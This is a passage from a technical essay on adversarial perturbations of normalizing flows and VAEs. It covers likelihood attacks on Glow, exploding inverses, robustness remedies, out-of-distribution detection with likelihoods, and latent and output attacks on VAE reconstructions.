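A single image with 2 × 10¹⁰ bits per dimension among 10,000 could produce the average of 2.0 × 10⁶. That average is also far too large for the Gaussian theory to explain. For a fixed Gaussian, quadrupling the budget can multiply the increase in bits by at most 16, so an increase of 10.6 bits at 2 levels would become at most 170 at 8 levels. Pope and colleagues call Glow's CIFAR-10 values at budgets of 8 and above unstable. The safest reading is that some computation in the network became unstable and that the exact size of the figure is not meaningful.

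### Raising the density of noise

The opposite attack starts from an image of uniform random noise and searches for the small change that raises its likelihood most. In a Gaussian model the solution has nearly the same form as before:

$$a_i = \frac{c_i}{1 + \nu\lambda_i}, \qquad \nu \ge 0$$

The step now points towards the mean. In directions where $\lambda_i$ is small, $a_i$ is almost equal to $c_i$, so the attack first removes deviations along these directions, where they lower the likelihood most. In photographs these directions are typically differences between neighbouring pixels, so one would expect the attack to smooth the noise slightly.

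The opening example in the paper by Pope and colleagues reaches 4.2 bits per dimension with pixel changes of up to 8 levels. Comparing this with the 3.4 of genuine images understates the attack's effect, because uniform noise has an entropy of 8 bits per pixel value and no model can give it an average below 8. The attack therefore cut the figure by about half or more, while leaving an image that still looks like noise.

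A counting argument shows how much further such an attack could go. At most $2^{bD}$ images can have a probability of $2^{-bD}$ or more, because otherwise the total would exceed 1. Each of these images lies within 8 levels of at most $17^D$ others. Together they are therefore within reach of at most the following fraction of all $256^D$ possible images:

$$\frac{2^{bD} \times 17^D}{256^D} = 2^{(b - 3.91)D}$$

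This is tiny for $b$ below 3.91. At 3.9 bits per dimension and $D$ = 3,072, fewer than one noise image in a hundred billion has a suitable neighbour. An attacker limited to 8 levels therefore cannot push typical noise below about 3.9 on any model, so 4.2 is close to the best possible. An attacker would need at least 12 levels to reach 3.4, Glow's average for genuine images.

The argument holds only if the attacked image is stored as integer pixel values, since a continuous density can have thin spikes between them, and if the score comes from a valid probability distribution, which a numerically broken flow may not provide. It also applies only to noise, because random images are spread over the whole space, while out-of-distribution photographs could all lie close to images to which the model assigns high probability.

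### Numerical explosions

A flow can stretch a perturbation enormously even if each layer stretches it only modestly. Suppose Glow's latent vector has a standard Gaussian density and the entire rise to 2.0 × 10⁶ comes from that vector's length. Its entries must then average about 1,700 in size, instead of the usual 1. The attack moved each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale of length 1, so the flow has stretched the perturbation about 53,000 times. Compounded over 96 coupling layers, this takes a stretch of only 12% per layer.

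Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) explain why coupling layers permit such growth in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*. They use the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. An additive layer only shifts the second part of its input, $y_b = x_b + t(x_a)$, so its constant is at most 1 plus the constant of $t$. The affine layers of Real NVP and Glow also multiply $x_b$ by the scale $e^{s(x_a)}$.

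A small change in $x_a$ changes this scale, and the effect on the output is proportional to $x_b$. Larger values therefore make a layer more sensitive, and the layer passes larger values on to the next. Behrmann and colleagues prove that neither affine layers nor their inverses have a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Many versions of Glow replace the exponential with a sigmoid, which keeps the scale between 0 and 1, but the proof still applies. Since pixel values are bounded, a finite constant does exist for actual images, though it can be very large.

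Training provides some protection, but only near the training data. The Gaussian term of the likelihood penalises long latent vectors, which discourages excessive stretching, and the log-determinant penalises excessive shrinking. Behrmann and colleagues point out that both terms act only on the training data. The usual dequantization noise extends these data by up to one level around each photograph. A perturbation of 8 levels can move an input outside this range, where training has not directly constrained the network.

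They tested the inverse direction by passing images through a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and back again, which would return the original images in exact arithmetic. The table shows how often the reconstruction error was infinite.

| Images | Infinite reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0% |
| Places (scenes) | 24.9% |
| textures | 37.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% |
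| three kinds of random noise | 100% |

A Residual Flow, whose layers have bounded Lipschitz constants by design, never had an infinite error on any of these sets.

Behrmann and colleagues conclude that Glow's likelihoods are meaningless on images it cannot invert, because the change-of-variables formula requires an invertible function. Their test supports a somewhat weaker conclusion. Where the forward map shrinks distances almost to nothing, the inverse greatly magnifies rounding errors. But the likelihood depends only on the forward pass and its log-determinant, which may still be accurate. Still, the density-raising attack starts from uniform noise, and the 100% inversion failure rate there is a good reason to check the scores in higher precision. In a two-dimensional example with deliberately large models, an affine flow returned "not a number" for the density itself outside the region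 of the training data.

They also ran a PGD attack on invertibility, which comes closest to the attacks of Pope and colleagues. The models learned from faces with only 32 intensity levels, plus random noise as wide as one level. The attacker tried to make the reconstruction as bad as possible by moving each value within the range of that noise, about 4 ordinary levels either way. Reconstruction failed completely for two affine flows, although the attacked faces looked unchanged. Every image the attacker could produce was a possible training example, and all had the same true density, so unnatural inputs can't explain the failure.

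These experiments mostly show the inverse exploding, so they don't directly test the likelihood attack. To lower the density, a perturbation must make the forward map stretch or its log-determinant collapse. Affine layers allow all of these failures, which makes them a plausible common cause of Glow's two million bits, though this is an inference.

### Making flows more robust

One remedy is to restrict the layers. Behrmann and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose scales stay between 0.5 and 1, so no layer's scale can shrink a value by more than half. The model was stable on its own samples and fit CIFAR-10 about as well as the unrestricted versions, reaching 3.5 bits per dimension compared with 3.51 for the ordinary affine model and 3.55 for the additive one. However, the modified scale still has no global Lipschitz bound, and a flow with this scale was one of the two that failed under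 the invertibility attack.

Residual Flows withstood that attack, but the attack was weaker against them because inverting such a flow requires repeated approximation, and memory limits allowed the attacker to compute gradients through only five iterations. Their guarantee of invertibility also does little to protect likelihood, since a perfectly invertible flow can still lose thousands of bits of log-likelihood to a small perturbation. In the attacked model, each layer could stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.98, which allows a factor of about 10¹⁴ over 48 layers.

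Pope and colleagues instead use a hybrid procedure that trains the flow on genuine and attacked images together, as in the middle row of the Gaussian table. The resulting model gives 3.6 bits per dimension on genuine images and 5.9 under attack. The ordinary Glow gave 3.4 on genuine images, so hybrid training raises that figure by about 0.2. This increase is larger than Glow's 0.14 advantage over Real NVP on CIFAR-10.

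The improvement under attack is still substantial, since 5.9 bits per dimension is better than the 8 bits of a model that assigns equal probability to every pixel value. It helps a detector less, because attacked photographs are on average 2.3 bits per dimension worse than genuine ones, and a threshold at 4.0 would presumably still reject most of them. The 5.9 also depends on the search used to find bad perturbations, and a better search could only raise it. *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020) avoids this uncertainty for VAEs by training on a certified lower limit for the variational bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget.

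### Newer flows and flow matching

Glow and Real NVP are old models. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, interest in normalizing flows declined around 2021 and 2022 as diffusion models and transformers took over, then revived in 2025 with Apple's TarFlow. There seems to be no published likelihood attack on TarFlow, its successors, or recent image models trained by flow matching, though the literature is large and one could exist.

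Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity that gradually moves points from noise to data. Running the motion backwards gives a likelihood, much as with the probability-flow equation of diffusion models. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses such likelihoods to detect attempts to copy an intrusion-detection system for energy networks, flagging queries whose likelihood is too low. An attacker who has the model could in principle differentiate the likelihood through the numerical solver and apply PGD to it.

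Existing attacks on flow matching have goals other than lowering the likelihood. In *DRIFT* (2026), the attacker places a patch in a robot's camera view to divert its movements, which the control system generates by flow matching. The patch works best on average when the attacker optimises it against only the first step of the generation process. There, the camera image guides the flow, but in a likelihood attack the flow transforms the perturbed image itself, and in the opposite direction, from data to noise. The weakness of the first step therefore may not carry over.

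TarFlow is the more natural target, because it has an exact likelihood and trains on it directly. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, report the first result below 3 bits per dimension on 64×64 ImageNet photographs. Their model splits the image into patches and transforms each one by an amount that depends on the earlier patches:

$$z_i' = (z_i - \mu_i(z_{<i})) \odot e^{-\alpha_i(z_{<i})}$$

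This is again a shift and a rescaling, and a change in an earlier patch has an effect proportional to the magnitude of a later patch's values. Behrmann and colleagues did not analyse such autoregressive flows, but their argument about affine layers seems to apply. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) keep the likelihood objective in a successor, iTARFlow, which they apply to images of up to 256×256 pixels.

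The noise used to train TarFlow could make it much harder to attack. To improve the model's samples, Zhai and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training images with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 6.4 pixel levels. In a Gaussian model, this adds $\sigma^2$ to every variance, so no direction has a variance below $\sigma^2$. Adversarial training has a similar effect but requires an attacker.

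The benefit can be calculated for any data. Let $q$ be the density of the noisy images, $y$ a noisy image, and $\hat{x}$ the average of the clean images that could have produced it. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\log q(y) - \log q(y+\delta) \;\le\; \frac{\delta \cdot (y - \hat{x}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The distance between $y$ and $\hat{x}$ is typically no more than the size of the noise. If each pixel value changes by at most $\epsilon$, the loss per dimension is then at most $r + r^2/2$ nats, where $r = \epsilon/\sigma$. This bound is about 0.5 bits per dimension for a change of 2 levels and about 2.9 for 8 levels. Glow's average rose by 10.6 bits per dimension at 2 levels.

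The limit applies to the true density of the noisy images, which a trained network only approximates. There is some evidence that the approximation is good near TarFlow's own samples. Zhai and colleagues successfully remove the noise from a generated image by taking a step of $\sigma^2$ times the gradient of the model's log-likelihood. A density-lowering attack would use the same gradient with the opposite sign, but it would search for the places where the network is wrong.

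Not every TarFlow model uses this noise, either. Zhai and colleagues obtained the record likelihoods with ordinary dequantization noise, which is more than ten times weaker and gives no comparable limit. An experiment could attack both versions at 2 levels. If the version with Gaussian noise loses much more than 0.5 bits per dimension on noisy test images, its learned density must differ greatly from the true density near ordinary photographs.

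## Whether a low likelihood for a recognisable image is an error

The attacks on Glow show that its likelihoods are fragile, but whether the low values are wrong is a separate question. For a perturbed photograph of a frog, the case for calling them wrong goes like this:

1. The perturbed image still shows a frog.
2. Images of frogs belong to the distribution that the training images came from.
3. A good density model gives images from that distribution a high likelihood.
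4. The model gives this image a low likelihood, so it has made an error.

At a budget of 2 levels, people very probably still see a frog, but it is less clear that the image belongs to the distribution. CIFAR-10 contains many frogs, but its distribution is over image files rather than subjects. Each file is a photograph that a camera processed and the dataset's makers shrank to 32×32 pixels. That process may practically never produce a frog overlaid with the texture that lowers Glow's likelihood most. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, distinguish the object in front of a camera from the image that represents it. People who name a picture judge the object, while a density applies to the image. A very unusual image can therefore show an object that people easily recognise.

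Most of the dispute concerns the claim that a good model gives such images a high likelihood.

### How steeply a correct density can fall

As the Gaussian case showed, even an exactly correct density falls steeply along directions in which the images hardly vary. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) points out that a flow's training objective rewards a large log-determinant, which encourages the flow to become more sensitive to changes in the pixels. Researchers have long penalised this kind of sensitivity in classifiers, but a density model needs some of it to fit narrow data.

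A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose a camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 levels to every pixel value, and shrinking the photograph averages 16 original pixels into one. The noise in the small image is then 2/√16, or 0.5 levels. If no scene contains anything like the attack's texture, adding a fixed texture that shifts every value by $\epsilon$ levels lowers the correct log-density by an average of

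$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} \text{ nats per value}$$

For a change of 2 levels, that is 8 nats, or 11.5 bits per dimension. Glow's average rose by 10.6, so that rise does not prove that Glow is wrong. The two million bits at 8 levels are harder to justify. The same calculation gives only 185 bits, and reaching two million would require noise of about 0.005 levels, in files that record only whole levels.

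The conclusion about the smaller attack changes if the source occasionally produces grainier pictures. Suppose that one photograph in a billion has extra noise of 2 levels. The attacked frog could then be the original frog with noise that happened to match the perturbation. Such noise shifts a value by exactly the required 2 levels with a probability of about 0.12, which adds 3.05 bits per value. The rarity of grainy photographs adds another 30 bits for the whole image, or 0.01 bits per dimension. Under the true distribution, the original photographs average at most 3.4 bits per dimension, because no model can achieve a lower average on images drawn from that distribution. The correct average for attacked photographs would therefore be at most about 6.5 bits per dimension, and Glow's 14 would be far too high.

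CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, too few to tell whether grainy photographs make up a billionth of the source distribution or never occur. Researchers could avoid this problem by training a model on artificial images generated from a known density. They could then attack the model and compare its drop in log-likelihood with the drop under the known density, and any excess would be the model's error.

### High density and typical images

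Even without an attack, an image with a high likelihood may look nothing like a typical sample. In a Gaussian where each of 3,072 pixel values varies independently around mid-grey with variance $\sigma^2$, the uniform grey image has the highest density, yet a sample will practically never resemble it. The squared distance of a sample from grey, divided by $\sigma^2$, averages 3,072 and usually stays within a hundred or so of that. Samples therefore lie in a thin shell about $55\sigma$ from the peak. Each image in the shell has a lower density than those near the centre, but there are so many more of them that nearly all samples fall there.

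The grey image scores 0.72 bits per dimension better than the average sample, while the samples' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.018. An image can therefore have the best possible likelihood and still be 39 standard deviations from the samples' average.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose testing for a normal score instead of a high one. For a single image, the typical set contains every $x$ that satisfies

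$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \gamma$$

Here $H$ is the distribution's entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, and $\gamma$ is a tolerance. A good model therefore has to give most genuine images a likelihood near the average, which need not be high.

This corrects the argument about the frog but does not refute it. The attacked frog is at 14 bits per dimension, while genuine images average 3.4, so it is highly atypical as well as highly improbable. Typicality matters more for perturbations that raise density, because a two-sided test also rejects images whose likelihood is suspiciously high.

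Photographs also differ from samples of the Gaussian in that their likelihoods do not cluster around one value. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, find that the probability of an image varies significantly with its content. Their estimates do not depend on which images they used for training, so the variation is unlikely to come from memorising some photographs. A detector must therefore accept a wide range of likelihoods if it is to accept both busy and plain photographs, and an ordinary photograph of a frog in thick grass may have a low likelihood before anyone alters it.

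### Foreign photographs with higher likelihoods

Pope and colleagues cite the 2018 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues on likelihoods that rank images in the wrong order. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a small Glow model on one dataset and used it to score the test images of another, with no attacker involved.

| Training images | Scored images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 |
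| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | constant images | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

The whole distribution of scores shifts, so a few outliers cannot explain the averages. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in a VAE and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. The pattern was present throughout Glow's training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models left it almost unchanged. However, a Glow trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, so the pattern does not hold in both directions.

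These results weaken the argument about the frog because they show that a model's likelihoods need not reflect what an image shows. If a model trained on frogs can assign a higher likelihood to a picture of a house number than to one of a frog, the fact that a perturbed image still shows a frog is a poor reason to expect a high likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the ranking by contrast. They approximate the log-density near the mean image, which is much the same for both datasets. Writing $q$ for the foreign distribution, $p^*$ for the genuine one and $\Sigma$ for their covariances, they get

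$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \log p\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

The curvature $\nabla^2 \log p$ is negative near a peak, so images that vary less get higher likelihoods. Images of house numbers have a similar mean to CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. If this explanation is right, fading an image towards grey should raise its likelihood, and it does.

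The formula predicts the correct direction for any setting of a Glow whose layers all change volume by a constant factor. The size of the advantage is harder to explain. With a Gaussian that has independent pixel values and is fitted to CIFAR-10, the variances that Nalisnick and colleagues report give house numbers an advantage of only about 0.13 bits per dimension, while they observed 1.08. Most of the gap probably comes from the relations between neighbouring pixels. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* supports this with its finding that flows with coupling layers learn local pixel correlations and general-purpose transformations that are not specific to the training images.

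### Wrong densities or correct ones?

Researchers disagree about whether the backward rankings reflect errors in the models. On the typicality account, house numbers could lie in a region where the density is high but the total probability is tiny, as grey does in the Gaussian. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test that judges batches of images by their average score. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of pairs of house numbers and every batch of ten, while rejecting 1% of genuine CIFAR-10 batches. But when they trained Glow on CelebA, a dataset of faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value as those of the faces, and the CIFAR-10 images came out as more typical than genuine faces. No test based on likelihood alone could have reliably separated these two sets.

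*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports good results with a generalised typicality test and concludes that the failures of plain likelihood are not unequivocal evidence of a bad model. Other papers attribute the failures to the model. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting Gaussian peaks at 0, although 0 is highly atypical of the data. A model of the wrong shape can therefore assign higher likelihood to inputs unlike its training data, even after perfect training.

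Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also blame estimation error. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution, even with unlimited samples, so its correct probability is zero and any model that gives it a high likelihood is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two distributions are so separate, since adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either one gives every possible image a density above zero.

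A very small error would be enough to make a model of CIFAR-10 score house numbers better than frogs. Suppose a model has the correct density for CIFAR-10, except that it gives one billionth of its probability to a Glow model trained on SVHN. That Glow model reaches 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers, so the combined model would give them at most about 2.07, which is far better than its score for a typical frog. Its scores on CIFAR-10 would barely change, and it would generate one house number in a billion samples. This density would be right if CIFAR-10's source also produced one house number in a billion images, and wrong if it never produced any. Nobody could tell which is the case from likelihoods on test images or from the look of the samples.

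Another proposal tries to measure how much probability lies around an image. *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) reports that Kamkari and colleagues accept an image only if it has both a high likelihood and a high local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways the image can vary and remain plausible to the model. A region of high density that extends in very few dimensions has almost no volume, so it can contain almost no probability. This would explain how images of house numbers can receive higher likelihoods than images of frogs yet never appear among the model's samples, whether or not the density is correct.

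### Dependence on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise an objection that applies even to a perfect density. An invertible function $f$ changes how an image is represented without losing information, but by the change-of-variables formula the density falls where $f$ spreads images apart and rises where it squeezes them together. An ordinary change of brightness scale can therefore reverse a ranking. Suppose each pixel value $v$ between 0 and 1 is replaced with $v^2$. The derivative is $2v$, so bits per dimension change by the average of $\log_2(2v)$. They fall by 3.3 for a dark image with values near 0.05 and rise by 0.8 for a bright one with values near 0.9. If the dark image scored 4.5 before the change and the bright one 3.0, they now score 1.2 and 3.8, so the dark image now has the higher density.

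Le Lan and Dinh prove that such reversals have almost no limit. Choose any continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Leave every pixel value but the last unchanged, and replace the last one with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

The derivative of $z_D$ with respect to $x_D$ is $p/s$, so the new density is $p$ divided by $p/s$, which is $s$. Using typicality does not avoid the problem, because another change of coordinates makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, and then every image is typical. They also show that one can swap the densities of any two images without changing the overall distribution.

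They conclude that whether something is an anomaly should not depend on such choices, and that density-based detectors therefore rely on an unstated assumption about the representation. In one of their examples, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. The blacks occupy a thousand times as much of the colour space, so white and black have the same density, and a detector that uses the exact density does not flag the white pixels.

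For the perturbed frog, the objection is weaker than it looks. Squaring the pixel values can change which of two different photographs has the higher likelihood, but it barely affects the comparison between a photograph and its attacked copy. Around mid-grey, a change of 2 levels alters the correction for squaring, $\log_2(2v)$, by only 0.02 bits, while Glow's score moved by 10.6. More unusual coordinates could remove that gap too. But the perturbation budget is a distance in pixel coordinates, so a critic who calls those coordinates arbitrary cannot use the budget to show that the perturbation is small, and would need tests with viewers instead.

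A stored image has a probability as well as a density, and re-encoding the file does not change that probability. PixelCNN gives such probabilities and still ranks images of house numbers above images of frogs, so the choice of coordinates cannot be the whole explanation. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete data, but note that the way inputs are divided into discrete categories can be just as arbitrary.

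As a remedy, they prefer to score images by the ratio $p(x)/p_{\text{bg}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{bg}}$ describes a background of foreign images. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. However, this method requires someone to specify in advance what foreign images look like.

### Likelihoods of learned representations

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, argue that the problem comes from computing likelihood on pixels, not from likelihood itself. They confirmed that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 images still assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers, so a more modern model doesn't solve the problem. They then passed each image through an existing encoder, trained a diffusion model on the resulting lists of numbers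 (768 per image for several of the encoders), and used the probability-flow equation to compute the likelihood of each list.

They tested the method on four foreign datasets, with ImageNet photographs as the genuine images. The table gives the average AUROC for several encoders. The last column shows the better result from two simple baselines, one based on distance to the nearest training examples and the other on how far a representation departs from the main directions of the training data.

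| Encoder | Labels used to train it | Likelihood | Better rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | yes | 0.952 | 0.929 |
| DINOv2 | no | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| DINO | no | 0.872 | 0.900 |
| ResNet50d | yes | 0.832 | 0.897 |
| MAE | no | 0.638 | 0.666 |

The ViT result is good, although 23% of foreign images still pass at a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine ones. Ding and colleagues list the method as label-free because the diffusion model uses no labels, but the encoder was trained on labelled photographs. Adding labels to the diffusion model raises the AUROC to 0.964, just above the best competing method at 0.962. On microscope images, where tumours were the foreign class, the AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on microscope images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

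So the choice of encoder matters much more than the choice between likelihood and its alternatives. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's point about coordinates better than a general defence of likelihood. An encoder is not even invertible. It discards much of the texture and keeps what its training made useful, which is how prior knowledge about content enters the score. In such a space, it is more reasonable to expect an image of a frog to get a high likelihood because it shows a frog. But all these tests used unaltered images, and an attacker can also perturb an image to change its representation.

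### Errors in accepting and rejecting images

Someone who calls the low likelihood an error has a good reply to all these objections. Engineers rarely want a density for its own sake. A detector that uses the density to accept or reject images has failed if it rejects a frog image that the engineers wanted to accept, even if the density is exactly right.

A model with correct probabilities can be much worse at detecting foreign images than a model with incorrect ones. Suppose 90% of genuine photographs are busy and spread evenly over a million possible images, while the other 10% are plain and spread evenly over just ten. Each plain image is then about 11,000 times as probable as each busy one. If all foreign images come from the same ten plain ones, a detector that treats low likelihood as a sign of a foreign image has an AUROC of 0.05 with the correct probabilities, but 0.95 with a model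 that wrongly ranks the busy images higher.

Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when the distributions of genuine and foreign images overlap, a model proportional to $p(x)/q(x)$, where $q$ is the density of the foreign images, is the best possible detector and can beat the true density $p$. They regard this as an implausible consequence of assuming overlap, but one would also expect it if modelling the distribution of images and detecting foreign ones are different tasks. Using a score based on the model's gradients, Montazeran and Köthe found that partly trained Glow models mostly matched or beat fully trained ones as detectors. Ding and colleagues instead found, using likelihoods of DINOv2 representations, that a better fit to genuine images went with better detection.

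Zhang and colleagues also prove that no score works against every kind of foreign image. For likelihood, a counterexample can be built by moving the total probability of all images that share a given density onto a few of them. The new distribution can look completely different, but its scores are distributed exactly as before, so the AUROC is 0.5. A detector can therefore be judged only against a stated set of images to accept and reject.

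That requirement applies to the attacked frog too. Rejecting the photograph is a mistake for a wildlife survey, which loses a usable record, but a newspaper that checks pictures for tampering would want to reject the same file. Le Lan and Dinh themselves count adversarial inputs among the unusual situations that a system should flag. Density-raising perturbations leave less room for disagreement, because hardly any application has a use for a picture of static.

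## Attacks on variational autoencoders

An attacker who fools a VAE's encoder can lower the variational bound while barely changing the density. In a normalizing flow, which computes its density exactly, an attack that lowers the score also lowers the density. Most research on attacking VAEs studies a more visible result of fooling the encoder, where the decoder reconstructs the wrong picture.

### Three ways to change the reconstruction

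In the compression scenario of Kos and colleagues, the attacker wants the receiver to decode a different picture from the one that the sender compressed. The attacker has the whole VAE and a few images of the class that the receiver should see. Each of their three attacks starts from a source image $x$ and solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \lambda\,\|x' - x\|_2 + \mathcal{L}(x')$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the image, and $\mathcal{L}$ differs between the attacks. Let $\mu(x)$ be the average code the encoder gives an image $x$, and $G(x)$ the reconstruction from that code.

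The classifier attack trains a small network $c$ to recognise classes from latent codes. The attacker then fools this network as if it were an ordinary classifier:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} = -\log c(y_t \mid \mu(x'))$$

The loss attack uses the VAE's own training loss. The attacker picks a target image $x_t$, computes its reconstruction once, and puts that reconstruction where the loss would normally have the input:

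$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loss}} = \ell_{\text{rec}}\big(G(x_t),\, G(x')\big) + \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x')\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error. The latent attack ignores the decoder and matches the codes directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} = \|\mu(x') - z_t\|_2$$

The attacker can take the target code $z_t$ from one image or average the codes of many. Averaging gives the attacker some control over style. For example, the average code of several thinly written zeros should decode to a thin zero, even if the attacker has no image of exactly that zero.

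Kos and colleagues mainly attacked VAE-GANs, which are VAEs whose decoder is also trained to fool a second network, as in a GAN. VAE-GANs produce sharper pictures. The table shows the average size of the changes, with the root-mean-square change in brackets, measured in levels out of 255.

| Attack | ℓ2 change, MNIST | ℓ2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 MNIST images |
|---|---|---|---|
| classifier | 3.36 (31) | 1.77 (8) | 277 |
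| loss | 3.68 (33) | 2.36 (11) | 734 |
| latent | 2.96 (27) | 2.80 (13) | 236 |

The loss attack is slow because it runs the decoder at every step. The changes to the digits are large. A 7 and a 9 in Goodfellow's work were only 3.21 apart, so these norms don't show that an attacked digit is still recognisable.

The classifier attack often failed to change the reconstruction as intended. When the target was a 4, the automatic check recognized none of the reconstructions as a 4, and most looked like a 5. When the target was a 0, between 29% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the source digit, compared with 96% to 100% for the latent attack with an average code. Kos and colleagues explain that the classifier can be confident about codes that are far from those of any training image and that the decoder cannot turn into a plausible picture. On house numbers, they found no value of $\lambda$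 that made the classifier attack effective, so the smallest change in the table, 1.77, comes from a failed attack.

On house numbers, the latent attack produced about 85 convincing zeros in 100 attempts, compared with about 5 for the loss attack. The latent attack changed the images 19% more on average, because the attacks penalize the size of the change rather than fix it, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap in success. On faces, the loss attack did better, coming closer to the target with a smaller change (8.98 compared to 9.78).

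Both attacks work well on handwritten digits, but one of the comparisons looks wrong. For attacks aimed at single target images, Kos and colleagues report the same success rates for both attacks, to two decimal places, in all 90 pairs of source and target digits. They say they expected this because the targets were the same. Two different losses are unlikely to produce identical results for every pair, so I suspect one table is a copy of the other.

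A short calculation shows why the untargeted latent attack normally failed. It minimises

$$\lambda\,\|x' - x\|_2 - \|\mu(x') - \mu(x)\|_2$$

Suppose that moving the image by a distance $s$ moves its code by $ks$. The objective is then $(\lambda - k)s$. If $k > \lambda$, the objective falls as $s$ grows, so the optimiser keeps moving the image away from the original. If $k < \lambda$, the objective is lowest at $s = 0$, so the best solution is to leave the image unchanged.

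### Attacking the output

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, came to a different verdict on attacking the output. When they minimised the distance between the reconstruction and the target, they only made the reconstruction blurrier. They therefore attacked the latent code too, but compared whole distributions instead of average codes:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z \mid x_t)\big) + C\,\|\delta\|$$

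This gives a mismatch more weight in directions where the encoder is precise. They ran the attack on 25 pairs of images, with 100 values of $C$ for each pair, and found that the reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion to the distortion of the input. They concluded that autoencoders are much harder to attack than classifiers. In a classifier, the scores before the last step also changed in proportion to the distortion. The last step, which autoencoders lack, turns these scores into probabilities and converts the gradual change into a sudden switch of label.

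Kos and colleagues reply that the failed output attack sounds like their loss attack, which they call very successful. But their loss attack succeeded only 5 times in 100 on images of house numbers, which supports the earlier finding of failure more than their reply suggests. The optimiser may also get stuck on blurred images, because a blurred image is closer, pixel by pixel, to almost any target than a sharp image of something else is.

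Two years later, the same group tested both attacks again in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018). The paper plots the distance between the attacked reconstruction and the target against the distortion of the input, and measures the area under the curve. Distortion is scaled so that 100% is the distance from the original image to the target. An area of 100 means complete resistance. An area of 25 would fit a straight line that reaches the target when the distortion is half the distance between the two images, which is very visible.

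| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps | 95 | 47 |

DRAW is a VAE that generates an image step by step, attending to one patch at a time. Across all the models, including versions of DRAW without attention, the output attack was stronger than the latent attack, with an average of 33 compared to 46. This result depends on the 16-step versions of DRAW, and the latent attack was slightly better on the simpler models.

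So neither attack is best in general, and testing a defence with only one can be misleading. With the latent attack alone, the 16-step DRAW in the last row would have seemed almost invulnerable. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also report that no attack reproduced the target well without immediately visible distortion of the input. Kos and colleagues were more successful, but they attacked other models and counted a reconstruction as a success if it belonged to the right class, even if it did not match a particular target image.

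### Encoder or density?

When a VAE reconstructs a perturbed 7 as a 0, its density at that image has not necessarily fallen. The density does not depend on the encoder, so a wrong code can lower the variational bound but not the density.

It is possible to work out how much of the fall is the encoder's fault. The bound holds for any distribution over codes, so anyone who has the original image can score the attacked one with the original's codes. Suppose the decoder adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its output, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average reconstruction of the original. Then

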